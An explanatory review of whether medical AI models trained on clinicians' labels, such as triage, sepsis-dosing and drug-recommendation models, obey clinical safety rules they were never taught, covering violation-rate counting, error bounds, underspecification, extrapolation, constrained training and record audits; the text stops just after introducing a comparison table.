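# Do Medical AI Models Trained on Clinicians' Labels Obey Clinical Safety Rules They Were Never Taught?

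## Clinician labels, safety rules and what counts as breaking one

Medical AI models sort patients by urgency, suggest diagnoses, outline organs on scans and propose prescriptions. Developers usually train them on records of clinicians' judgements or actions in past cases, to reproduce those decisions for new patients. Experts wrote the rules in older decision-support software, so each rule had a known origin, whereas a learned model's behaviour depends on its data (Challen, 2019, *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*). Clinicians still use explicit rules to describe what is safe, and a learned model may or may not obey them.

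In most American emergency departments, a triage nurse assigns each arriving patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) describe KATE, a model from the company Mednition that predicts this level from what the nurse knows at triage. They built it from 147,052 visits to two hospitals, mostly using the level the nurse assigned as the target.

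One simple safety rule is that an adult whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) is 90 or below should never be classed as non-urgent. The limit comes from British practice. On *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a chart from the Royal College of Physicians, a systolic pressure of 90 or below scores 3, the maximum for any single measurement, and the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response to any single 3. Nothing in KATE's training required the model to follow this rule. The nurses' manual, the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), has no such cut-off either. Its adult limits cover heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and it leaves low blood pressure to the nurse's judgement. KATE's inputs did include vital signs and a count of how many were in a risk zone, so it had the information to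 learn something like the rule. Ivanov and colleagues reported how often KATE matched expert opinion, but gave no figure for any rule of this kind.

### What the model learns from

In supervised training, each past case pairs a patient's data $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. The model $f$ makes a prediction $f(x_i)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how far the prediction falls from the label. Training changes the model so as to lower the average loss over all $n$ cases:

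$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This average is the training objective. KATE's algorithm, XGBoost, lowers it by adding decision trees one at a time, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The formula has no term for blood pressure limits, so the model can learn about them only from the labels. A good average does not show whether it has. In *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026), versions of a telephone triage model for eye complaints had similar overall agreement but differed widely in how many emergencies they rated routine.

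A safety rule forbids certain outputs, however good the model's average performance is. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly distinguishes an objective to maximise from a constraint on unacceptable behaviour. It adds that even a constraint may be too weak if it only limits violations on average, because one rare violation can be severe.

Studies also differ in what $y$ is. A clinician label is a judgement or action that a clinician recorded and that the model learns to reproduce. The standard example is the triage nurse's ESI level, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) treats as the ground truth in MIMIC-IV, a large public database of records from a Boston hospital. Such labels include the clinicians' mistakes. In the KATE study, three experts settled the correct level for 729 randomly drawn visits. The nurses had matched that level in 59.8% of the visits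 and KATE in 75.9%. KATE did better partly because the experts had also reviewed 19,652 training records and changed the level in 11,682 of them. They picked records where the model and the nurse disagreed, so that share is a poor guide to how often nurses err in general. KATE's labels are therefore a mixture of nurses' and experts' judgements, which matters when tracing one of its errors to its source.

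Recorded actions, such as prescriptions, are also clinician labels, but they are less strictly defined than ESI levels, which can be checked against the handbook. A prescription shows what a doctor did that day, and the reason, such as an allergy or a patient's refusal, may be missing from the data. Models that recommend drugs learn from these records, and researchers usually grade them by how much their recommendations overlap with what the doctor prescribed.

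An outcome label records what happened to the patient. In the *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (2025), the label is positive if the patient died in hospital or had an unexpected admission to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival. Death is purely an outcome, but admission to intensive care is partly a doctor's decision, so this label overlaps somewhat with clinician labels. Treatment also affects the label, since a patient whom the staff saved counts as one who did well.

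Large language models learn first from general text. Developers then often adjust them with human feedback, which *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026) describes as a widely used way to steer such models. People, who in medical work may be clinicians, rate the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single overall rating mixes safety with fluency and helpfulness. When *ProMedical* (2026) replaced a medical reward model's explicit criteria with one overall score, the model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 88.50% to 83.15%.

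The eye-triage model in *Guideline-as-Oracle* falls outside all of these because its labels come from a guideline. Those labels already contain the rule, so if the model followed it, that would be little evidence that models trained on clinicians' labels do too.

### Types of safety rule

A safety rule is an explicit statement of what a model must or must not output in given clinical circumstances. Its trigger is the condition that makes the rule apply to a patient.

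The blood pressure rule is a threshold rule, meaning that some outputs become unacceptable once a measurement passes a limit. Under a strict threshold rule in the ESI handbook, a baby of 28 days or younger with a temperature above 38°C must get level 1 or 2. The handbook's adult limits are softer. A nurse should reassess an adult whose heart rate is above 100, but the level may stay the same. In one of the handbook's examples, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 correctly stays at level 3. A researcher who has only the model's outputs can test the newborn rule, but can't tell from a level 3 whether anyone has reassessed the adult.

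In an override, one finding decides the case regardless of the others. For example, some cancers of the womb lining carry a mutation in a gene called POLE, and these can look aggressive under the microscope but behave mildly. According to *Beyond Molecular Classification*, the 2025 European guideline classes them as low risk at stages I and II and recommends no further treatment after surgery. In *EndoGov*, Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that models combining tissue images with genetic data are prone to break this rule because the mutation is rare and the visual evidence is plentiful. This safety rule mostly protects patients from too much treatment rather than too little.

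A monotonicity rule forbids risk to fall when one measurement worsens and all the others stay the same. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write it as

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \epsilon$$

where $x$ is a patient's record, $x'$ is the same record with the one measurement made worse, $f$ is the predicted risk and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, 0.01 in their work. Their examples for intensive care include a rise in lactate (a blood marker of failing circulation) and a drop in oxygen saturation. No single output can break a rule like this. A violation shows up only when someone runs the model on both versions of the patient.

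Forbidden combinations are most familiar from prescribing, where two drugs may each be reasonable alone but dangerous together. Studies usually count these by pairs of drugs, as *RES-MR* (2026) does in the interaction rate it reports for its drug recommender, and the resulting figures are easy to misread. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, so a list of ten with one dangerous pair has a rate of about 2%, even though the patient is certainly exposed to an interaction.

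The last type of rule forbids certain sequences or shapes. Under the ESI handbook, a nurse may change a waiting patient's level only to a more urgent one. A model that re-scores waiting patients breaks this rule if it moves one to a less urgent level, even if each level looks plausible alone. For scans, the equivalent is impossible anatomy, such as a heart outline in which the left chamber has a gap in its muscular wall and opens directly onto the lung.

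### Counting violations

The violation rate is the share of cases meeting the trigger in which the output breaks the rule:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{cases that meet the trigger and break the rule}}{\text{cases that meet the trigger}}$$

Dai and colleagues call the same ratio the "conditional logic-violation rate". The table applies it to ten invented adults, using the rule that a patient with a systolic pressure of 90 or below must not be assigned ESI level 4 or 5.

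| Patient | Systolic pressure | Nurse's level | Model's level | Result for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84 | 2 | 2 | obeys |
| 2 | 88 | 4 | 4 | inherited violation |
| 3 | 79 | 2 | 4 | introduced violation |
| 4 | 90 | 3 | 3 | obeys |
| 5 | 86 | 4 | 3 | obeys (the nurse did not) |
| 6 | 132 | 4 | 4 | no trigger |
| 7 | 118 | 2 | 5 | no trigger |
| 8 | 145 | 5 | 5 | no trigger |
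| 9 | 91 | 4 | 4 | no trigger |
| 10 | not recorded | 3 | 3 | no trigger on record |

Five patients meet the trigger and the model breaks the rule for two of them, so its violation rate is 2/5, or 40%. Dividing by all ten patients would give 20%, and adding more patients with healthy blood pressure would move that rate towards zero without making the model any safer.

Patient 2 is an inherited violation, meaning that both the model and the labels it learned from break the rule. Patient 3 is an introduced violation, meaning that the model breaks the rule although the labels follow it. Better labels should help with patient 2, but the label for patient 3 needs no correction. Agreement with the nurse, which is 7 out of 10 here, counts patient 2 as a success and patient 5 as an error.

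The distinction is less clear on real test data. A model has never seen its test patients' labels, so "inherited" has to mean that it picked up a habit from similar cases. The nurses' violation rate in the table is also 40%, so comparing only the two rates would suggest that the model had added no violations, although it failed a patient whom the nurse got right. Research on drug recommendation uses both ways of counting. *Natural Language-Assisted Multi-modal Medication Recommendation* (2025) found that 8.2% of drug pairs in doctors' prescriptions in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston data, were listed interactions. It presents its model's similar rate as a strength because it takes this as evidence that the model simulates how physicians prescribe. *HiRef* (2025) also counts the interactions that appear in the model's recommendations but not in the recorded prescriptions, which comes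 close to counting introduced violations.

A violation rate means little without its exact rule and patient group, because small changes in a rule's wording can change the rate a lot. If "non-urgent" means level 5 only, the model in the table has a violation rate of zero. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tested six language models on 100 emergencies from a set of Nigerian primary-care cases and gave all of them a safety score of 100%, because none advised treating the patient on the spot. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) applied a stricter rule, under which an emergency must go to hospital immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model not trained on clinicians' triage labels, broke that rule in 77 of 100 cases by advising referral within the day. For drug pairs, *MMM* (2025) reports an interaction rate of 25.1% in MIMIC-III prescriptions, three times the 8.2% above, presumably because it used a different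 interaction list or selected different records.

Missing data cause a problem that is harder to notice, because a rule cannot apply to a value that nobody entered. Patient 10 may have had a pressure of 70, but it was not in the record, so the rule did not apply. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system. If the step that reads the genetic data misses an abnormality, the system does not apply the rule that depends on it.

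### Where rules come from, and what breaking one means

Most rules come from professional bodies. A working party of the Royal College of Physicians wrote *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the report on which the British chart is based. For womb cancer, ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), the pocket version of the European guideline, grades the evidence for each recommendation and acknowledges 228 outside reviewers. Clinicians using it are expected to apply independent medical judgement in each case. Drug interaction rules come from databases, commonly DrugBank and TWOSIDES. TWOSIDES infers side effects from statistical associations.

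Someone then has to turn the written rules into code, and this step gets much less scrutiny. For *EndoGov*, one researcher translated guideline tables into 12 rules and a second checked them. Its POLE rule applies at every stage and overrides the rule for advanced disease, so a stage III tumour with the mutation is classed as low risk. The 2025 guideline gives no firm treatment guidance for that group, so a model that called such a tumour high risk would break the coded rule without contradicting the guideline. Wu and colleagues tied each of their 12 intensive-care rules to a published source or a stated consensus, but have not yet had clinicians review them. For *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), AI coding assistants wrote the rule code and the researchers reviewed it, which they say is not independent clinical validation. Sometimes the source is inconsistent. In the ESI handbook,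 the main chart has the nurse *consider* level 2 for a feverish two-month-old, while a later chapter calls for at least level 2.

Breaking a rule also does not always harm the patient. *HiRef* notes that many drug pairs on the TWOSIDES list appear in real prescriptions, and clinicians sometimes have good reason to depart from a rule. The blood pressure limit is a prompt for attention. Under *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a single score of 3 leads to hourly monitoring and a review by the medical team, who may decide that nothing more is needed. A model can also follow the rules and still be unsafe. For patient 7 in the table, the nurse chose level 2 and the model chose level 5. If that patient came in with chest pain that suggested a heart attack, this may well be the most dangerous error of the ten, but it does not break the blood pressure rule.

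## What low training error does and does not guarantee about a rule

Developers nearly always report how often a model agrees with its labels, but seldom how often it breaks a particular safety rule. The agreement rate limits how often the model can break the rule only if the labels are consistent with the rule. Even then, the limit is usually too loose to be useful when the situations that trigger the rule are rare.

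### The limit that overall error sets

Suppose that every label obeys the rule. An output that breaks the rule then differs from its label, so every violation is also an error. Let $n$ be the number of patients, $e$ the share of them for whom the model disagrees with the label, and $p$ the share who meet the trigger. The model makes $en$ errors, and its violations cannot outnumber them:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{violations}}{pn} \le \frac{en}{pn} = \frac{e}{p}$$

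A model that is 98% accurate on 10,000 patients makes 200 errors. If 200 of those patients have a systolic pressure of 90 or below, the model could wrongly rate all of them non-urgent, rate everyone else correctly, and still be 98% accurate. In the table, accuracy stays at 98% while the frequency of the trigger varies.

| Patients meeting the trigger, out of 10,000 | Errors | Highest possible violation rate |
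| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 200 | 200 | 100% |

So when the labels follow the rule, its trigger is common and the error is low, accuracy alone is decent evidence that the model mostly obeys the rule. But many safety rules have rare triggers, such as the POLE mutation in womb cancer. The limit is also a worst case, and if errors fell evenly across all patients, the violation rate could not exceed 2% in any row of the table. Errors are unlikely to fall evenly when the trigger is rare, because the model has had few examples to learn from.

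KATE, the triage model, disagreed with the experts' level in 24.1% of visits. Even if the experts always followed the blood pressure rule, the limit would drop below 100% only if more than 24.1% of patients had a pressure of 90 or below, which can be true of very few emergency departments. The limit is this loose in large part because it counts errors that have nothing to do with the rule. For instance, choosing level 3 when the label is 2 is an error, but it doesn't rate the patient as non-urgent. If only 20 of the 200 errors in the example moved a patient from levels 1–3 into levels 4–5, the limit for the rarest trigger would fall from 100% to 10%. Better still, a developer can test the model only on patients who meet the trigger. Then $p$ is 1, and the limit is the error rate in that group.

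The error rate must also be measured on patients the model did not see in training. A model that has memorised its training cases makes no errors on them, so it breaks no rule on them if the labels comply, but it may still break one for new patients. Even if a model breaks the rule for none of 200 new patients who meet the trigger, its true violation rate could still be about 1.5%, because a model with that rate would show no violations in about one in twenty such tests.

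### When clinicians break the rule too

Now drop the assumption that the labels comply, and let $q$ be the share of patients meeting the trigger whose label breaks the rule. Each violation by the model is either an error or a match with a rule-breaking label, so

$$\text{violation rate} \le \frac{e}{p} + q$$

The first term bounds the violations the model introduces, and the second bounds those it inherits from the labels. Lower error can shrink only the first term, so a model that matched every label would still have a violation rate of exactly $q$.

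In practice, models give similar patients similar outputs rather than matching each patient's label, so their outputs depend on what clinicians usually do with patients of that kind. Suppose a model must rate patients as urgent or non-urgent, and clinicians break the rule by rating non-urgent a share $q(x)$ of the patients who meet the trigger and have the same recorded data $x$. If the model rates all of these patients non-urgent, it disagrees with a share $1-q(x)$ of the labels. If it rates them all urgent, it disagrees with a share $q(x)$, so the more common label gives the lower error. A model that minimises error will therefore break the rule for all of these patients if clinicians break it more than half the time, and for none of them if clinicians break it less often than that.

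This can erase some of the clinicians' lapses and make others universal. Here are 200 invented patients, all with low blood pressure:

| Kind of patient | Number | Nurses chose non-urgent | Model chooses non-urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, with chest or abdominal pain | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| Young, with a minor complaint | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The nurses and the model both violate the rule 25% of the time, but the model's violations all involve young patients, none of whom it rates urgent. A patient-by-patient count would class 15 of those 50 violations as introduced by the model because the nurse rated those patients correctly, even though the model learned the pattern from the nurses' labels. Training favours the model in the table over one that always obeys the rule, because it disagrees with only 30 of the 200 labels, while the obedient model would disagree with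 50.

More data of the same kind does not help. It only gives the model a more precise estimate of $q(x)$, and so makes it more certain that the commonest label breaks the rule. Changing how the model turns probabilities into decisions can help. Many classifiers train on log loss, which scores a predicted probability $s$ of "non-urgent". Its average over patients with data $x$ is

$$-q(x)\log s - \big(1-q(x)\big)\log(1-s)$$

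which is lowest when $s = q(x)$. If the model answers "non-urgent" whenever $s$ is above 50%, the majority label wins as before. If the developer raises that cut-off to 90%, the model breaks the rule only where more than 90% of clinicians do. The price is that it also rates more patients urgent who do not need it.

When there are more than two choices, a model can learn to break a rule that only a minority of clinicians break. Suppose that for one kind of patient 30% of nurses choose level 2, 30% choose level 3 and 40% choose level 4. Of these, only level 4 breaks the rule. A model that predicts the most common choice would give 4 and break the rule, even though most nurses obeyed it. A model trained on the same labels to predict the average level would give 3.1, which rounds to 3 and obeys the rule. The two models differ only in their loss function.

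When a model is trained with a loss that fits averages, bad labels can affect it even if they make up less than half of the data. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) studies a simplified case in which each label is the sum of a simple pattern that obeys the desired property, a more complicated bias that may not, and random noise. Its model stands in for a neural network in which only the last layer learns. Under the paper's assumptions, a model too small to represent the bias obeyed the property, because it could fit only the simple pattern. A larger model also fitted the bias and broke the property, and more data did not fix this. In the paper's simulations, this happened even when the bias affected only a small fraction of the labels. Real clinical models are more complicated, but the result counts against the hope that scale alone will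 remove the problem.

### Rules that labels cannot score

A model can match every label in its training data and still predict a lower risk when a patient's lactate rises. The usual loss only measures how far the model's output for each patient is from that patient's label. Testing a monotonicity rule means comparing the model's outputs for a patient and for a copy of that patient with, for example, higher lactate, which no clinician has labelled.

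Pairs of real patients can rarely provide the missing evidence. Ten measurements, each sorted into just five bands, give nearly ten million possible combinations, so two patients who differ only in lactate will seldom turn up. When they do, their labels may differ for reasons that aren't in the record.

A very accurate model would have to obey approximately. Let $g$ be the true risk, which never falls as the measurement worsens, and suppose that the model $f$ is always within $\eta$ of it. Then

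$$f(x') \ge g(x') - \eta \ge g(x) - \eta \ge f(x) - 2\eta$$

so the predicted risk can fall by at most $2\eta$. To guarantee the tolerance of 0.01 that Wu and colleagues used for their intensive-care rules, the model would have to be within half a percentage point of the true risk for every patient and every altered copy. Developers measure average error on real patients, which is a much weaker condition, and they do not know the true risk.

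Between the data points, the model's design strongly influences the shape of the curve. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The resulting function is made of straight pieces joined at bends. In *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), small networks with twelve such units learned the curve $x^2$ from between 5 and 150 evenly spaced points. With more points, the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the bends were better placed. Where data are sparse, the pieces stay long and their slopes depend on a few points.

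Overman and colleagues measured this failure on non-medical data. They trained XGBoost, the algorithm behind KATE, on 9,568 records of a power plant's measured output, which engineers expect to fall as a reading called exhaust vacuum rises. When they changed only that reading in a record, the model's prediction moved the wrong way in 75% of tests. A model with no preferred direction would fail about half the tests, so this one seems to have learned mostly the opposite relationship, perhaps because other readings change along with the vacuum.

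A milder version of the same problem affects forbidden drug combinations. Here the labels contain the relevant information, since each prescription lists all the drugs together, but a model that scores each drug separately loses it. Suppose that among similar patients 60% received drug A, 60% received drug B and only 20% received both. Each drug is the majority choice on its own, so the model recommends both to all of these patients, even though doctors avoided the pair in 80% of cases.

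### Equally accurate models that behave differently

If the labels don't fully determine how a model behaves, two models with the same accuracy may treat a rule differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is an epidemic model fitted only to the first weeks of an outbreak. Fast spread with a short infectious period can match the early case counts as well as slower spread with a long infectious period, but the two predict very different peaks.

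They also tested for this effect in medical networks by training ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed only in their random starting values. They performed similarly on familiar images but varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Ten skin-condition models likewise had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types. Both sets of models were trained on labels from doctors who had read the images.

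The third experiment used records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Blood tests, rather than clinicians, defined the target. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models and then altered the timing and selection of lab tests. Models with similar accuracy on the original records reacted differently to the changes. This matters because the timing of a test partly reflects hospital routine, which may differ at another hospital.

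These experiments tested accuracy and stability but did not count violations of a safety rule. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) came closer, though its models were trained on an outcome, prostate cancer survival, rather than on clinicians' labels. An ordinary model ranked patients as well as one forced to obey monotonicity rules, but it broke those rules even where data were plentiful, so violations are not limited to sparse regions.

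Underspecification also means that a model's test results may not apply after it is retrained. If a developer retrains it from a new random start, its violation rate may change even if its accuracy hardly does. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to add the variation between random starts to the usual comparison of two models in medical imaging, which raised the evidence needed to call one better. The paper is about accuracy, but the same caution seems sensible for violation rates.

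If many models are equally accurate, some of them may follow the rule, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that adding requirements need not reduce accuracy. Whether it does depends on the labels. When clinicians usually break the rule, as with the young patients above, no model that follows it can match their labels as well as one that breaks it. Accuracy also fell in the power-plant test, where forcing the expected slope raised the mean squared error from 10.19 to 16.21.

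### Rare and extreme measurements

Many safety rules matter most at values that the training data barely contain, and there the type of model largely decides the output.

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether systolic pressure is below 88, and gives the same output to all patients who reach the same end point, or leaf. If 88 is the lowest pressure at which the tree splits, a patient with a pressure of 50 gets the same output as an otherwise identical patient with a pressure of 87. XGBoost adds the outputs of many trees, so its output is also constant below the lowest pressure at which any of them splits.

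This is harmless if the lowest group already gets an urgent rating, but the extreme patients may never form a group of their own. Developers often stop trees from creating very small leaves, to keep them from memorising individual cases. If five training patients had a pressure below 70 and each leaf must hold at least 20, those five have to share a leaf with at least 15 others, whose labels then dominate the leaf's rating. KATE had some protection because its count of risk-zone vital signs already marked dangerous cases.

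Outside the training range, the outputs of ReLU networks follow nearly straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). As an input moves away from the origin in any direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the outputs almost perfectly outside the training range, often from just beyond its edge.

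The line's direction depends on the patients with the lowest pressures in the training data. If risk rises steadily as pressure falls towards the edge of the training range, the network will predict still higher risk beyond it, as it should. But if the few lowest readings came from faulty cuffs on healthy people, whom the nurses sensibly rated non-urgent, predicted risk may fall as pressure drops past the edge. A patient with a real pressure of 45 would then get a lower risk than one with 75. A classifier usually converts its final score into a probability, so a line that rises or falls far enough gives a probability near 100% or 0%. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks can be extremely confident far from their training data.

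Xu and colleagues also found that a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction. Clinical data rarely meet either condition. Very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, so risk is not linear in temperature. Some combinations of measurements hardly occur, such as very low blood pressure with everything else normal. A model may never have had to learn the risk of low blood pressure alone, because a fast heart rate nearly always came with it.

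Networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, instead tend towards a constant outside the training range, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). But guessing a whole network's behaviour from one unit is risky. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is flat on one side and sloping on the other, yet Rocha and colleagues found that a network of GELU units diverged on both sides.

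### Making the rule a condition of training

The remaining option is to tell the training procedure about the rule. Let $r(x, f(x))$ be a score that is above zero when the output breaks the rule for patient $x$. Training then becomes

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r\big(x_j, f(x_j)\big) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } j \text{ that meets the trigger}$$

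The condition does not involve the labels, so it applies even where most clinicians broke the rule. It can also cover relations between outputs if $r$ compares a patient with an altered copy.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out what this guarantees for new patients. With enough training samples, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting model has an average loss within $\epsilon$ of the best that any rule-abiding model of its type could reach, and it obeys the rule on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the population. The number of samples must be at least

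$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. Ordinary learning without rules needs a number of samples of the same order, so in this sense rules do not make learning harder. For practical planning the formula is of little use. With $d$ at 1,000, modest by the standards of neural networks, and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the fraction is already about ten million.

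The guarantee allows some violations, which raises the $e/p$ problem again. If $\epsilon$ is 2% of all patients and 2% of patients meet the trigger, the model could break the rule for every patient who meets it. But the theory allows the samples for the rule to come from a different population than the samples for the loss. A developer can draw the rule samples only from patients who meet the trigger, and $\epsilon$ then limits the violation rate among those patients directly. This also requires far fewer patients. If 2% of patients meet the trigger and the violation rate among them must be at most 1%, sampling from all patients would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.02% and, by the formula, about 50 times as many patients who meet the trigger as sampling only from that group.

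Developers more often add a penalty for violations to the loss, which is easier but carries no such guarantee. Training then minimises the sum of the label error and the penalty, so a model can end up violating the rule in some cases where doing so improves its agreement with the labels. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that standard theory covers this sum but not the rule itself. A larger penalty may help, but for neural networks there may be no penalty size that gives both obedience and good performance.

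Strict conditions are hard to enforce in neural networks too, since training may fail to find a model that meets them even on the training data. Chamon and Ribeiro's practical method gives each condition an adjustable weight and searches for the weights that enforce the conditions with the least loss of accuracy. They prove that the result is close to the ideal one, and that the extra loss of accuracy depends on how flexible the model is and how strict the conditions are.

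*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, June 2026) showed how rare cases can undermine this. Its example is to choose a number $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value of $x$ between 0 and 1. Since $x$ can come arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is $\theta = 0$. A learner with a sample of $N$ values instead chooses the smallest $x$ in the sample. If values near 0 are reasonably common, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If they are extremely rare, it may shrink only as fast as $1/\log N$, so that squaring the sample size halves the error. The learner's answer still satisfies the condition for nearly all values of $x$, as the 2020 guarantee requires, and fails only for the smallest ones.

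The proposed remedy is to cap the weights, which lets training relax the condition for a few cases at a fixed penalty. This makes results on new data more predictable. But cases that strongly affect the solution and seldom appear in the data have the largest weights, so they reach the cap first. With a safety rule, these could well be the patients in greatest danger.

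## Record audits in which clinicians also break the rule

A record audit uses past patients' records to compare how often clinicians and a model break a safety rule. A researcher writes the rule as code, runs it over the records to find every case where the rule applies, and counts the clinicians' violations. The researcher then runs the model on the same cases and counts its violations. Audits of sepsis treatment and drug prescribing found that clinicians often broke the coded rules, and that models trained on their records mostly broke them at similar rates. Penalising violations during training reduced the models' violations but did not eliminate them.

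### Hazardous doses in sepsis care

Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree on the right doses. A program called the AI Clinician recommends doses of both. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) audited the program on 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. They followed a safety-engineering method called AMLAS and used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, two of underdosing and two of overdosing.

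| Trigger (pressures in mm Hg) | Hazardous decision | Points meeting the trigger | Clinicians' hazardous decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or below, central venous pressure of 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
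| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or above, central venous pressure of 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Mean arterial pressure is an average over the whole heartbeat, so it is lower than systolic pressure. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and gives a rough idea of whether a patient needs fluid.

By this definition, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated at 53.7% of the points where it occurred. Across all four hazards, they made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer. The four counts in the table exceed the clinicians' total by 1,000 when added together, presumably because some decisions met two definitions. Festor and colleagues report the clinicians' total as 2.2% of all decision points, but the clinicians' violation rate was roughly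 14% among the approximately 150,000 points that met any trigger.

The program made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians for three of the hazards. For the third hazard in the table, which had only 661 cases, the difference was not statistically significant. These results held over a range of blood pressure cut-offs. But the significance test treats every decision point as independent, and one patient can contribute many, so the differences are less certain than the test suggests.

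The AI Clinician learns from doctors' recorded actions by reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions that lead to the highest total reward rather than simply imitating doctors. The reward is positive if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and negative if the patient had died. In effect, the program trains on an outcome label, so its violations are weak evidence about models that copy clinicians' labels. But it can learn what works only from treatments that clinicians chose, because the records contain no others.

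Festor and colleagues trained a separate set of models to predict when clinicians would make each hazardous decision. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and low lactate, perhaps because these patients seemed fairly well otherwise. If most of them survived, a reward for survival gave the program little reason to treat them, which may explain why the reward did not remove more of the hazards.

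Festor and colleagues then added the rules to the reward and retrained the program. They subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision met one of the hazard definitions, having found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the program's behaviour. Hazardous recommendations fell by 6% to 18,929, which is 12% below the clinicians' total. The retrained program made these recommendations on the records it had trained on, even though its reward function penalised them. It also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often than the original, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure.

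The retraining also lowered the program's estimated policy value from 99.5 to 90. This is the estimated average total reward if doctors acted on every recommendation, and the clinicians' own decisions scored 0. The retrained program's score includes the new penalties and would have been lower even with identical survival, so the drop does not show that more patients would die. The estimate is also fragile because it uses records of one set of decisions to judge another. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe and hazardous decisions because of this problem. Yet their conclusion that the program became safer without losing performance depends on this score, which combines survival and penalties.

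### Interacting drugs in prescriptions

Medication recommenders are much closer to pure imitation, since they learn to reproduce the lists of drugs that doctors prescribed. Researchers usually report their interaction rate, the share of recommended drug pairs that are known to interact.

*GAMENet* (Shang, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) compared doctors and models on MIMIC-III, using the drugs that doctors prescribed in the first 24 hours of a stay. Pairs of drugs that interact made up 7.77% of all pairs in the doctors' lists. Repeating the patient's previous prescription gave 7.91%, and logistic regression, a basic statistical model, gave 7.86%. More elaborate models without interaction data ranged from 7.97% to 9.49%. Shang and colleagues concluded that it is hard for a model without such data to remove interactions that already exist in practice. One older model, LEAP, had a rate of 5.32%,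 but its lists overlapped least with the doctors'.

GAMENet uses a table of known drug interactions both as an input and as a penalty during training. Using both lowered its interaction rate from 8.53% to 7.49%, slightly below the doctors' rate, without reducing its accuracy. *SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) achieved a lower rate with an adjustable penalty. Its model trains only for accuracy while a patient's recommended drug list stays below a chosen interaction rate, and shifts weight from accuracy to the penalty when the list exceeds that rate. The paper introduced this adjustment because doctors sometimes prescribe interacting drugs by mistake, so learning to match their prescriptions can increase interactions.

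The table gives results from both papers. Overlap is the number of drugs on both the doctor's and the model's list divided by the number on either. RETAIN is a general model for patient records that has no interaction data. The pairs-per-list column is a rough calculation from the average list length and the rate.

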